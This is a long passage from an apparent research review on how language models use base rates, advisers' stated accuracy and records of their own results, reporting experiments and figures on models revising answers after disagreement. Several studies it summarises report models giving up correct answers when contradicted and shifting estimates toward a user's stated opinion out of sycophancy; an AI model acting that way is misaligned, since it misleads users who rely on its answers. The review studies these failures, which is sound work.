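DeepSeek R1 identified that it needed Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the medical calculation, but made an arithmetic mistake in using it and gave 50% for the book next to the cat. Results on Potash's numerical problems suggest that such mistakes have become rare.

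In the version without advice, o3-mini reasoned that the cat was unlikely to be lying and gave too little weight to the base rate, how often the card is in each place. A subtler version of this mistake is to use a rate for the wrong group. One of Potash's problems concerns 300 batteries from two production lines. Of the batteries that technicians charged slowly, 67% kept their capacity, but most of the slowly charged batteries came from the better line. If every battery were charged slowly, 60.5% would keep their capacity. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, even though it gave the correct rate for each line when asked separately. This happened on one problem, and most models avoided it. But a model makes the same kind of mistake if it applies its accuracy on all tax questions to the ones that users dispute.

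#### Base rates about people

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied the third possibility with GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) in five experiments, which had 48 conditions and more than 5,000 trials. In one scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then learned that one of the two had performed surgery and revised its estimate. The typical starting estimate was 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. The models also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Both revised their starting estimates almost as Bayes' theorem required, given their own numbers.

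The order of the questions affected the answers. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it then gave a probability of 100% in all 210 trials. When it made those estimates last, it typically gave a probability of 95%. GPT-4o showed a similar effect. Writing down the relevant rates apparently made the models more likely to use them.

The researchers then described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. In a preliminary experiment, both models always said the two were equally likely to be doctors, as did 93% of people in an earlier study. The models also rated a person who said the man was more likely to be a doctor, scoring qualities such as fairness, accuracy and intelligence from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. In the main experiment, the models gave these ratings shortly after they had used a similar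 base rate in a problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy.

The surgery example is weaker evidence than it appears, because in at least 99% of trials in the first experiment both models had estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If nurses never operate, anyone who has operated is a doctor regardless of sex, so "equally likely" is the correct answer. It would be wrong if some nurses did operate. Suppose 70% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors, and nurses perform surgery at a tenth of the doctors' rate. A man who has operated would then have a 96% chance of being a doctor, and a woman who has operated would have an 81% chance.

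The same defence is less convincing for the other occupations in the study. Both models gave low ratings to someone who said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. They did the same for similar claims about firefighters putting out a fire and construction workers pouring concrete. People other than butchers do carve pigs, so the base rate should still count. Human participants were less harsh about these occupations than about doctors, but the models gave low ratings for all of them. Their ratings look more like the result of a fixed rule against reasoning from sex than of a calculation.

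This reluctance should not affect how a model uses the row in the accounting firm's table, because the model's own accuracy on tax questions is not a statistic about a social group. It might affect how the model uses a figure about users. For example, if the system prompt said that customers without accounting training are wrong in 80% of their objections, the model might not apply that rate to the customer it is talking to.

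### Whether reminders help

The obvious remedy for a model that overlooks base rates is to remind it of them. When Araya suggested using natural frequencies, o3-mini gave a correct solution, but Araya ran each prompt only once, so this could be chance. Bini and colleagues told 12 models to think like a rational investor, which raised the share of rational answers on the belief questions by 3.3 percentage points.

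Other instructions made models less accurate. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on judgment problems that included base-rate neglect. Prompts designed to counter bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. This result also covers other errors, such as sticking with a bad investment because of the money already spent, so the effect on base rates alone may be different. But some such prompts would clearly be wrong for an accuracy table. In a later part of the study, Huang and colleagues told the models that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance. A model that took this advice would ignore an accuracy table, which consists of such examples.

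Correct statistical information can also make answers worse. Bini and colleagues showed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro a graph of 40 past values and asked them to predict the next ones. The models judged fairly accurately how strongly each value depended on the one before. When they were also told the type of formula that generated the series, they overestimated this dependence.

### Memorised solutions and remaining weaknesses

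Textbooks and websites contain many versions of the medical problem, so a model may solve it by recalling the solution. Bini and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. Three of their questions tested the same principle, that small samples vary more than large ones. GPT-4 answered two of them correctly in all 100 runs and the third in none. Llama 3 70B scored 88%, 0% and 100%. A model that understood the principle in general should not fail one version every time. The principle matters for reading a table in which one row summarises 400 questions and another only 20.

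*OptimismBench* (2026) shows a similar gap in more recent models. Under the conjunction rule, the subject of one of the best-known problems in psychology, two things cannot be more likely together than either is alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never broke this rule in 50 English items. But on a less familiar requirement, that estimates should move consistently in one direction as a "dose" increases, their answers went the wrong way about 29% and 33% of the time. Familiarity may explain the gap, but the second kind of problem may also be harder.

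Potash's problems used invented names and randomly generated numbers, so the 2026 models cannot have memorised the answers and must have applied a method. They may still have recognised the problems as probability exercises, which is easy when the prompt lists several rates and asks for a number between 0 and 1.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They argue that models process the information they receive accurately but do not check its source or validity, and they count base-rate neglect among the biases that persist across model generations. This is a theory, and it fits the 2026 results on fully specified problems badly. It fits better where a model has to decide for itself what a rate is or which one applies.

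Longer reasoning does not seem to explain why some models do better. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent and used about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. Wordings of the same question that prompted more reasoning did not produce more consistent answers.

### From textbook problems to accuracy tables

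These results suggest that a current model can do the calculation for a disputed tax answer if the prompt supplies all the numbers, as it would when an independent adviser of known accuracy challenges it.

The accounting firm's model will rarely have all the numbers, and will have to estimate from the conversation how often users dispute right and wrong answers. That task is closer to Potash's verbal problems, where the average error was 0.69 log-odds. In the earlier example, a disputed tax answer had a 53% chance of being right. An error of 0.69 log-odds would move the model's estimate to either 36%, which would lead it to yield, or 69%, which would lead it to hold.

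Textbook problems also include an explicit request for a probability, which prompts the model to calculate one. A user who writes "that's wrong" makes no such request, and the accuracy table may be thousands of words earlier in the context. Mondal et al. (2026) found in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* that when models had to take known probabilities into account while completing a text, the results often diverged from the correct values, and ordinary multiple-choice tests did not detect these errors. A model could therefore pass every test in this section and still fail to use the table in a conversation.

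Finally, the base rate in an accuracy table describes the reasoner itself. In the medical problem, the person doing the calculation has no stake in the test result and no separate opinion about whether the woman is ill. A model in a dispute has already worked out an answer, and its reasoning may seem so convincing that its average accuracy looks irrelevant, much as base rates looked irrelevant to Kahneman and Tversky's participants once they had read the personality sketches. If the model is completely certain, then under Bayes' theorem neither the table nor the objection can change its mind, just as a 0% rate for nurses made the man's and the woman's prospects identical. A model can also make the opposite error, as in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment. Textbook problems cannot show which error a model will make, because nobody in them disputes what the model has said.

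## Do models give another party's stated accuracy the right weight?

In their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's stated accuracy. Most of the models gave up their answers more often when that accuracy was higher. But disagreement lowered their confidence more than twice as much as it should have. In some models, a tendency to keep their own answers when they could see them largely offset this overreaction.

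### An experiment with an imaginary adviser

Each question had two answers to choose from, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true value. Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model they studied most closely, got about 76% of these questions right. They moved the options closer together for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which kept those models' accuracy at about 78%.

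The adviser, supposedly another language model, did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely. They varied three things:

- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10
- the advice, which agreed with the model, disagreed with it, or had "xx" in place of an answer
- the model's own first answer, which was either visible or replaced by "xx"

Combining six accuracies, three kinds of advice and two displays gives 36 conditions. In each condition, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each answered 500, and o1-preview answered 150.

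Psychologists cannot run the hidden-answer condition on people because they remember what they have just said. With a language model, the researchers could record its answer and confidence, delete the answer and ask again. They measured confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters "a" and "b", corrected to match its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. OpenAI does not release these probabilities for o1-preview, so for that model the researchers could count only how often it changed its answer. They then calculated how confident an ideal Bayesian observer with the same initial confidence would be after hearing the advice.

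Gemma 3 12B's final confidence matched the ideal almost exactly on average when its answer was hidden and the adviser's answer was "xx". Asking the question twice therefore did not distort its confidence, and any large deviation in the other conditions must come from the advice or the visible answer.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Both Gemma models, GPT-4o and o1-preview changed their answers more often when a disagreeing adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not they could see their first answer. The exception was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, on which the stated accuracy had no measurable effect. It changed its answer in 47% of cases when the adviser agreed with it and in 34% when the adviser disagreed.

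The other models' confidence depended on the stated accuracy but changed too much. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer when the adviser disagreed, and 1.095 times as much when the adviser agreed. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone does not explain these results, because a model that simply gave too much weight to others' opinions would overreact similarly to agreement.

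These averages understate the problem with weak advisers. If an adviser is always right, the ideal observer drops all its confidence in a disputed answer, so no model can overreact. If an adviser is right half the time, the ideal change is zero and the ratio has no meaning. A better measure is the *switching point*, the initial confidence above which a model keeps its answer more often than not. For an ideal observer this equals the adviser's accuracy, by the rule derived earlier. The researchers estimated it for Gemma 3 12B, with its answer hidden, from 10,000 questions per condition:

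| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma 3 12B's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is 50% accurate, so its disagreement carries no information. The prompt described 50% as random chance, yet Gemma usually switched unless it was more than 77% sure. Random variation explains little of this, because the published averages imply that Gemma changed a hidden answer only about 12% of the time when it received no advice. Being contradicted evidently made Gemma more likely to switch, whatever the adviser's stated accuracy. Adding "users are right half the time" to the system prompt would not stop a model like this from being swayed by worthless objections.

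The stated accuracy also had too much influence. Raising the adviser's stated accuracy from 50% to 70% should raise the switching point by 0.85 on the log-odds scale, but it raised Gemma's by about 2.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it equated the adviser's 70% accuracy with a 70% chance that the adviser's answer was correct. That is true only before the model considers its own evidence. A model that took 70% as the final probability would give its own answer a 30% chance, however sure it had been, and would switch to the answer of any adviser with a stated accuracy above 50%. This could explain part of the excess in the second and third rows, but not the first. A deployer can avoid the ambiguity by describing the adviser's record ("right on 70% of past questions") and letting the model estimate the chance that this particular answer is correct.

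### The pull of an answer the model can see

In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its earlier answers. When the adviser disagreed with Gemma 3 12B, the model switched in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden, but in 39.2% if it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

The bias appeared even without advice. When the models could see their answers, their confidence was on average 21 percentage points above the ideal for Gemma 3 12B and about 14 points above it for both Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. The increase was unjustified because a model's initial confidence already reflects whatever led it to the answer.

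Gemma was reading the question, so simply copying the visible answer doesn't explain the result. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it never got wrong, and sometimes replaced its correct answer in the transcript with the incorrect one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own answer in only 8.8%.

Another possible explanation is that models favour anything written in their context over what they remember from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts were also in the context. The bias remained, with Gemma switching answers in 17.2% of cases when its answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, averaged over all kinds of advice.

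The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to switch only when the answer appeared to be its own, which suggests a tendency to stay consistent with itself. A deployer could remove this bias by hiding the model's first answer before it reconsiders, but the bias would then no longer offset the model's overreaction to disagreement.

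The balance between the two errors differs by model. The table covers only cases where the adviser disagreed. Its last two columns give the average gap between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Confidence gap, answer hidden | Confidence gap, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
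| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

Gemma 3 27B scores almost perfectly when it can see its answer, but only because two large errors offset each other. The measure also lets overconfidence on some questions cancel underconfidence on others. GPT-4o had the same bias toward its own answer when there was no advice, but an objection outweighed that bias. A system prompt urging models to stand by their answers would therefore move GPT-4o closer to the ideal and Gemma 3 12B further from it.

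The same pattern appeared in other subjects. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on factual questions with four options. The model used the initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible, and it weighted agreeing and disagreeing advice separately. Without further fitting, it closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematical word problems.

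### What may have changed since

GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and the Gemma 3 models from early 2025. The Gemma models and GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. The adviser never gave a reason for its answers, and the questions were about the latitude of small towns, which people rarely argue about with a chatbot. Given Potash's results, 2026 models might do much better than Gemma 3 if they worked through the calculation.

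Research from 2026 suggests that the basic problem has not gone away. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models combine their own view with an answer proposed by a user or by a tool such as a calculator. They describe the result with a formula that works in log-odds:

final log-odds = *w* × (model's initial log-odds) + (effect of the proposed answer).

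An ideal observer has a *w* of 1 because it keeps all of its initial confidence and adds the new evidence to it. On arithmetic problems, every model measured had a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65.

A low *w* has much the same effect as exaggerating the adviser's accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers and has a *w* of 0.4. When contradicted, it behaves as if it had been only 71% sure. If a 70% adviser contradicts it, the model ends up about 51% sure of its answer when it should be 79% sure, even though it has judged the adviser's accuracy correctly. A *w* of about 0.43 would also explain why Gemma 3 12B's switching point rose with the adviser's accuracy more than twice as fast as it should have. It would not explain Gemma's response to the 50% adviser, because an adviser that is right half the time gives a model no reason to prefer the other answer, however little the model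 trusts its own.

*w* also depended on the source. Models kept more of their initial view when a user proposed an answer than when a tool reported the same one. This suggests that the accounting firm's model may be more likely to accept a wrong figure from a tax calculator than a wrong claim from a customer.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models adopt wrong answers that they can reject when asked only to check them. In separate trials on the same items, they asked models to check a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models solving the problem adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when checking. A more accurate figure for the adviser's reliability would not fix this, because the model already had better evidence about the particular answer and did not use it.

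### When the other party is the user

A model may move toward a user's opinion out of sycophancy or because the opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by attributing the same opinion to different people. The researchers asked models for probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end in a deal or that people in a given country would find an action acceptable. One version of each prompt contained no opinion. In another, a stranger with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and in another the user believed it. Moving toward the stranger's view may be reasonable, so the researchers counted only the additional movement toward the user's view as sycophancy.

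The shifts below are in log-odds. A shift of 0.08 raises a 50% estimate to 52%, and a shift of 1.16 raises it to 76%.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Additional shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

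About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift came from being told that somebody held the opinion. Without the stranger for comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to the stranger's opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the table, shifted little in either case.

The comparison does not establish how far a model *should* move, because the model has no information about either person's accuracy, and a user who took part in the negotiation might well know more than a stranger. If both versions had stated the same accuracy, any remaining difference would be much clearer evidence of sycophancy, and the researchers could have calculated the ideal shift.

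Atwell and colleagues calculated a different kind of ideal. They asked each model how likely the outcome was initially, and how likely a new piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then used Bayes' theorem to compute what the model's final probability should be, given those answers. The user's opinion moved models further from this value when their estimates were already too high, and usually closer when they were too low. Much of that is simple arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is too low tends to bring it closer to the calculated value. But that value doesn't account for the opinion itself, so a model that gave a well-informed user's opinion exactly the right weight could score worse than one that ignored it.

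Training reduced the model's preference for the user but made it shift more for a stranger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own estimates that agreed best with Bayes' theorem, training it to give the same estimate whether the opinion came from nobody, a stranger or the user. The additional shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for the stranger rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model still moved a long way for either.

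A warning that a user's statement is unreliable may also have little effect on current models. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined investment advice based on a user's answer to a question about risk tolerance. In the survey data behind the study, the answers had a reliability of 0.47, meaning that a little under half of the variation reflected real differences in attitude. Because the answers are this unreliable and the other facts in a user's profile also predict part of the attitude, a one-level change in the answer should move an adviser's estimate of the attitude by only a third of a level.

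With a cautionary note in the prompt, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still gave the answer 96–100% of the weight they gave it without the note. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%, while the statistical standard is 33%. The models responded to a note with the opposite message, so they evidently read such notes. These results are limited evidence about disputes, because the model has no rival answer about a person's attitude to risk, and it is often sensible to take people's word about their own preferences.

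### Judging an adviser from past answers

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) provides some evidence that models give a rate more weight when it summarises more observations. Models received a summary of earlier observations and then some new ones. When the stated number of earlier observations was four times as large, the models gave the summary 3.2 to 4.8 times as much weight, close to the statistically correct fourfold increase. Models may therefore also give appropriate weight to accuracy tables that include the number of questions tested.

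The models still gave recent evidence too much weight. After a record of 64 observations, 16 new ones should account for about 20% of an estimate, but in three models they accounted for 32–38%. Asking for an expected count instead of asking about the next toss also multiplied the influence of a stated rate by 4.4 in one model and 1.9 in another.

If nobody has calculated an adviser's accuracy, a model could try to estimate it from earlier exchanges. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models five earlier questions with answers from four other models, then a new question with answers from the same four advisers. In the harder version, one adviser was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The models first had to name the most reliable adviser.

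On general exam questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the right adviser 93–100% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, they did so 85–92.5% of the time and two small Qwen3 models 40–52.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers' sample transcript does not mark which earlier answers were correct, so a model has to judge them from its own knowledge. This makes the method less useful in a dispute, because a model is better at recognising a good record in subjects it already knows well, where it has less need of advice.

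Models do not always use an adviser's record even when they have it. In a simpler test with two advisers, Zhou and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct final answers, then swapped the advisers' roles so that the one with the good record was now wrong. If the models had relied on the record, their accuracy should have collapsed. When Qwen2.5-3B could read the advisers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose slightly on coding, so it was judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record.

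The model was not solving the questions independently either. On the mathematics questions, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4% when it saw only the advisers' answers and both were wrong. Before training, it had solved 51.4% of these questions without advisers.

To fix this, the researchers split the task in two. The model first reads only the history and summarises how reliable each adviser has been. It then receives the new question and the advisers' answers, with its summary in place of the history. With three deceptive advisers, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the exam questions from 84.4% to 97.8% without any training. GPT-5-mini's score rose only from 84.4% to 87.8%.

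Training helped some of the smaller models. With two advisers, rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for naming the reliable adviser as well as for its final answer raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 77.0% to 89.2% on coding. Applying the extra reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable adviser from the current answers. With four advisers, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the exam questions from 70.0% to 83.3%, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 84.4% to 82.2%. The tests had only 90 exam questions and 40 science questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

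Models could rely too much on an adviser's record. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% alone and 97.5% with the two-stage method. When the adviser with the good record began giving wrong answers, Gemini's score fell to 35.0%, which means it accepted many wrong answers it would not have given alone. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.0% to 75.0% in the same test.

Five correct answers do not justify that much trust. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, a record of five out of five implies an expected accuracy of 6/7, or about 86%. That is slightly below Gemini's own 90%, so Gemini should usually have kept its answer when it disagreed with the adviser. The summary made this comparison difficult because, in the version that produced the 35.0%, it named the most trustworthy adviser in a single sentence without giving the adviser's accuracy or the number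 of answers behind it. Adding "Right on 5 of 5 questions" would have let the model compare the adviser's record with its own confidence.

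## Does a record of its own results change what a model does?

A model also needs to know how often it is right itself if it is to weigh an adviser's record against its own answer. Several experiments gave models such information: a list of past successes and failures, a scored history of the model's confidence, or just a statement of confidence or doubt. Many models became more or less cautious overall, but they improved only slightly, if at all, at telling which of their answers were wrong. None of these experiments gave a model its accuracy by domain and then had a user dispute an answer, so they are indirect evidence for the accounting firm's case.

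### What models know without a record

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which exam questions each of the two would answer correctly. Given only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's results, and also Qwen's. When they were given the answers too, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Qwen gets more of the exam questions right (83.5%, compared with 78.3% for Llama), and that advantage mattered more than having written the answers.

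A model trained on past results judged Llama 3 70B's answers much better than Llama itself did. Given one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones, Llama assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model trained on the past results of eight models including Llama, did so 85% of the time. Its probabilities were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for Llama's. Llama had no training for this task, which accounts for some of the difference. But training on eight models' results also worked better than training on one model's, partly because language models tend to have trouble with the same questions.

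Models also overestimate their chances of success before they start a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. In a test with longer tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at these tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering gave no better estimates than the others.

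A model's stated confidence may predict its behaviour better than it predicts whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then in a separate step showed them the answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale ranked a right answer above a wrong one in only 53–65% of pairs, compared with 62–80% for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

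This would be unsurprising if the model decides by checking its confidence against a threshold, because its confidence would then predict the decision well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the model's choice but was almost useless for predicting correctness. The mismatch also appeared in four reasoning models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) showed that internal confidence helps cause such choices. Altering a model's activations to raise its confidence made it abstain less often, and lowering its confidence had the opposite effect.

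When a model says in a dispute that it is 95% sure, that figure may therefore be a better guide to whether it will hold its answer than to whether it should. So stated confidence is also a poor basis for the record suggested earlier, which lists a model's accuracy at different confidence levels. A deployer with access to the answer probabilities would do better to group answers by those.

### Nine contracts and a running record

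Barkan and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to giving a model its own track record and watching what it does. The model plays a software contractor and is offered a programming task that pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code. It states its chance of success, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns the result. The model gets nine offers in a row, and the earlier tasks, decisions, code and results stay in the context with its running profit.

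The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the offers at each position were solvable. They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, as would one that declined every offer. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per offer.

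GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to its record. Its stated chance of success and its acceptance rate were almost the same at the ninth contract as at the first, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated chance of success somewhat, but it was still too high. Its acceptance rate fell much further, to roughly the ideal 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became less overconfident and earned much more as they gained experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general ability did not guarantee these improvements.

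The successful models became stricter about which tasks they accepted, without becoming much better at recognising the ones they could solve. Being stricter can still raise earnings. In an invented example, a model faces 100 tasks it can solve and 100 it cannot. If it accepts 98 of the solvable tasks and 90 of the others, it earns $8. If it becomes stricter and accepts 64 and 35, it earns $29. The same ability to tell the tasks apart could produce both results. Over the nine contracts, this ability improved a little in most models and got worse in several smaller ones.

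The remaining weakness was overconfidence. Every model still estimated that it would succeed more than half the time, although it could not do half of the tasks. Yet the models acted sensibly on these inflated estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, nearly all of a model's decisions fit a single cut-off, with the model accepting contracts when its stated probability of success was above it and declining them otherwise. A contractor who cares only about average profit would accept at anything above 50%. The models were risk-averse and required a higher probability, so a small drop in confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts.

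Several features of the experiment make it hard to say how much the record did by itself. The system prompt instructed models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. These instructions were there from the first contract, so they do not by themselves explain the later change, but they did give the models a way to interpret failures. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances. And a model gets no result for a task it declines, so its record covers only the tasks it accepted.

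Holding a disputed answer is like accepting a contract because the model takes a risk based on its own ability. But the accounting firm wants its 90% figure to stop the model from giving up right answers too easily, and this experiment mostly shows models learning to take fewer risks. The published averages combine good and bad records, so they do not show whether a string of successes would make a model more likely to hold its answer.

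### Fifty scored answers before each question

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a record of their confidence as well as their results. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers 50 four-option questions about common misconceptions. With each answer it states a confidence between 25%, the success rate of guessing, and 99%.
2. It learns whether it was right and receives a score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one costs 87. At 99%, the figures are 60 and 187.
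3. A program turns the game into a text that lists each round's answer, confidence, result and score, with running totals. It labels the model overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.
4. The researchers place this text before each new question and add the instruction "Let's think step by step."

With *k* options and a stated confidence of *c*, a right answer earns 30 log₂(*kc*) points and a wrong one earns 30 log₂(*k*(1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)), which is negative for any confidence above the guessing rate. This rewards honest confidence. On four-option questions, a model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 points per question if it states 70%, but only 13 if it states 90%.

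The researchers tested four models on academic exam questions, trivia and school mathematics. The table shows the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy, in percentage points. "Record" means the text from the game, and "reasoning" means the instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Neither | Record only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 17.6 |
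| Gemma 3 27B | 45.2 | 41.2 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 15.9 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 13.9 |
| o3-mini | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Average | 31.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 13.0 |

The full method reduced the average gap by 58%, but most of that reduction came from reasoning. The record alone reduced the gap by only about 10%, though it narrowed it for all four models, with and without the instruction to reason. Adding the record did not make the models more accurate. Average accuracy went from 63.5% to 62.6% without reasoning, and from 77.8% to 77.4% with reasoning.

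The record also did not reliably help models separate right answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 64.1% to 65.8% on average. With reasoning, it fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. As in the contract experiment, the record mainly changed the models' overall confidence.

The exact scores seem to have had little effect on the models. Fang and colleagues tried a second rule, under which a right answer earns *c* − 1/*k* and a wrong one loses the same amount. This rule does not reward honesty, although they describe both rules as doing so. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.4 × (*c* − 1/*k*), so it does best by always claiming the highest confidence allowed. Even so, the calibration error under the two rules differed by only about 1 percentage point on average. Most of the effect may have come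 from the plain record of what the model claimed and whether it was right.

A longer history did not always help. Ten rounds of the game often worked about as well as fifty, and a hundred rounds increased Llama's calibration error on the academic questions from 32.9 to 38.2 points.

This record came from questions about misconceptions, and the models then applied it to other subjects, so it was not an accuracy table for those subjects. The mismatch was worst for Llama on school mathematics. When Llama answered without reasoning, it got 12.8% of the problems right, and its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 83 points. The record from the game reduced this gap to 77 points. A table stating that Llama solves 13% of such problems would have given it the information it needed, although the contract experiment suggests that some models would still not have lowered their confidence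 enough.

Results on similar questions can help more. For each answer a model had to judge, Xiao and colleagues put the five most similar past examples from a database in the context, each marked right or wrong. When Qwen3-32B judged answers from Gemma 3 27B with these examples, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 79.6% of pairs, up from 72.5%, and its calibration error fell from 16.6 to 11.9 points. Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same help. The examples may also contain facts that bear on the new question, so the improvement may not come entirely from information about Gemma's reliability. Still, the result suggests that the firm's model would benefit more from seeing its past results on home office questions than from seeing its average on all tax questions.

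### Following a signal and using it well

A figure in the system prompt could change a model's behaviour without improving its decisions. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) separated these two effects in *Nudgeability* by inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning. The model worked on a question with a tool available, such as a web search. They kept its reasoning up to the point where it was about to stop and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called the tool. Since everything before the inserted sentence was identical, any difference in tool use came from that sentence.

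The study covered nine open models and two sets of 1,000 questions each. Tool use was higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

To find out whether the changes were useful, the researchers had each model answer the same questions without a tool. A change suited the model's ability if it led the model to call the tool on a question it had got wrong alone, or to answer a question by itself that it had got right alone. In the median case, only 42% of changes suited the model's ability, 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been made on randomly chosen questions.

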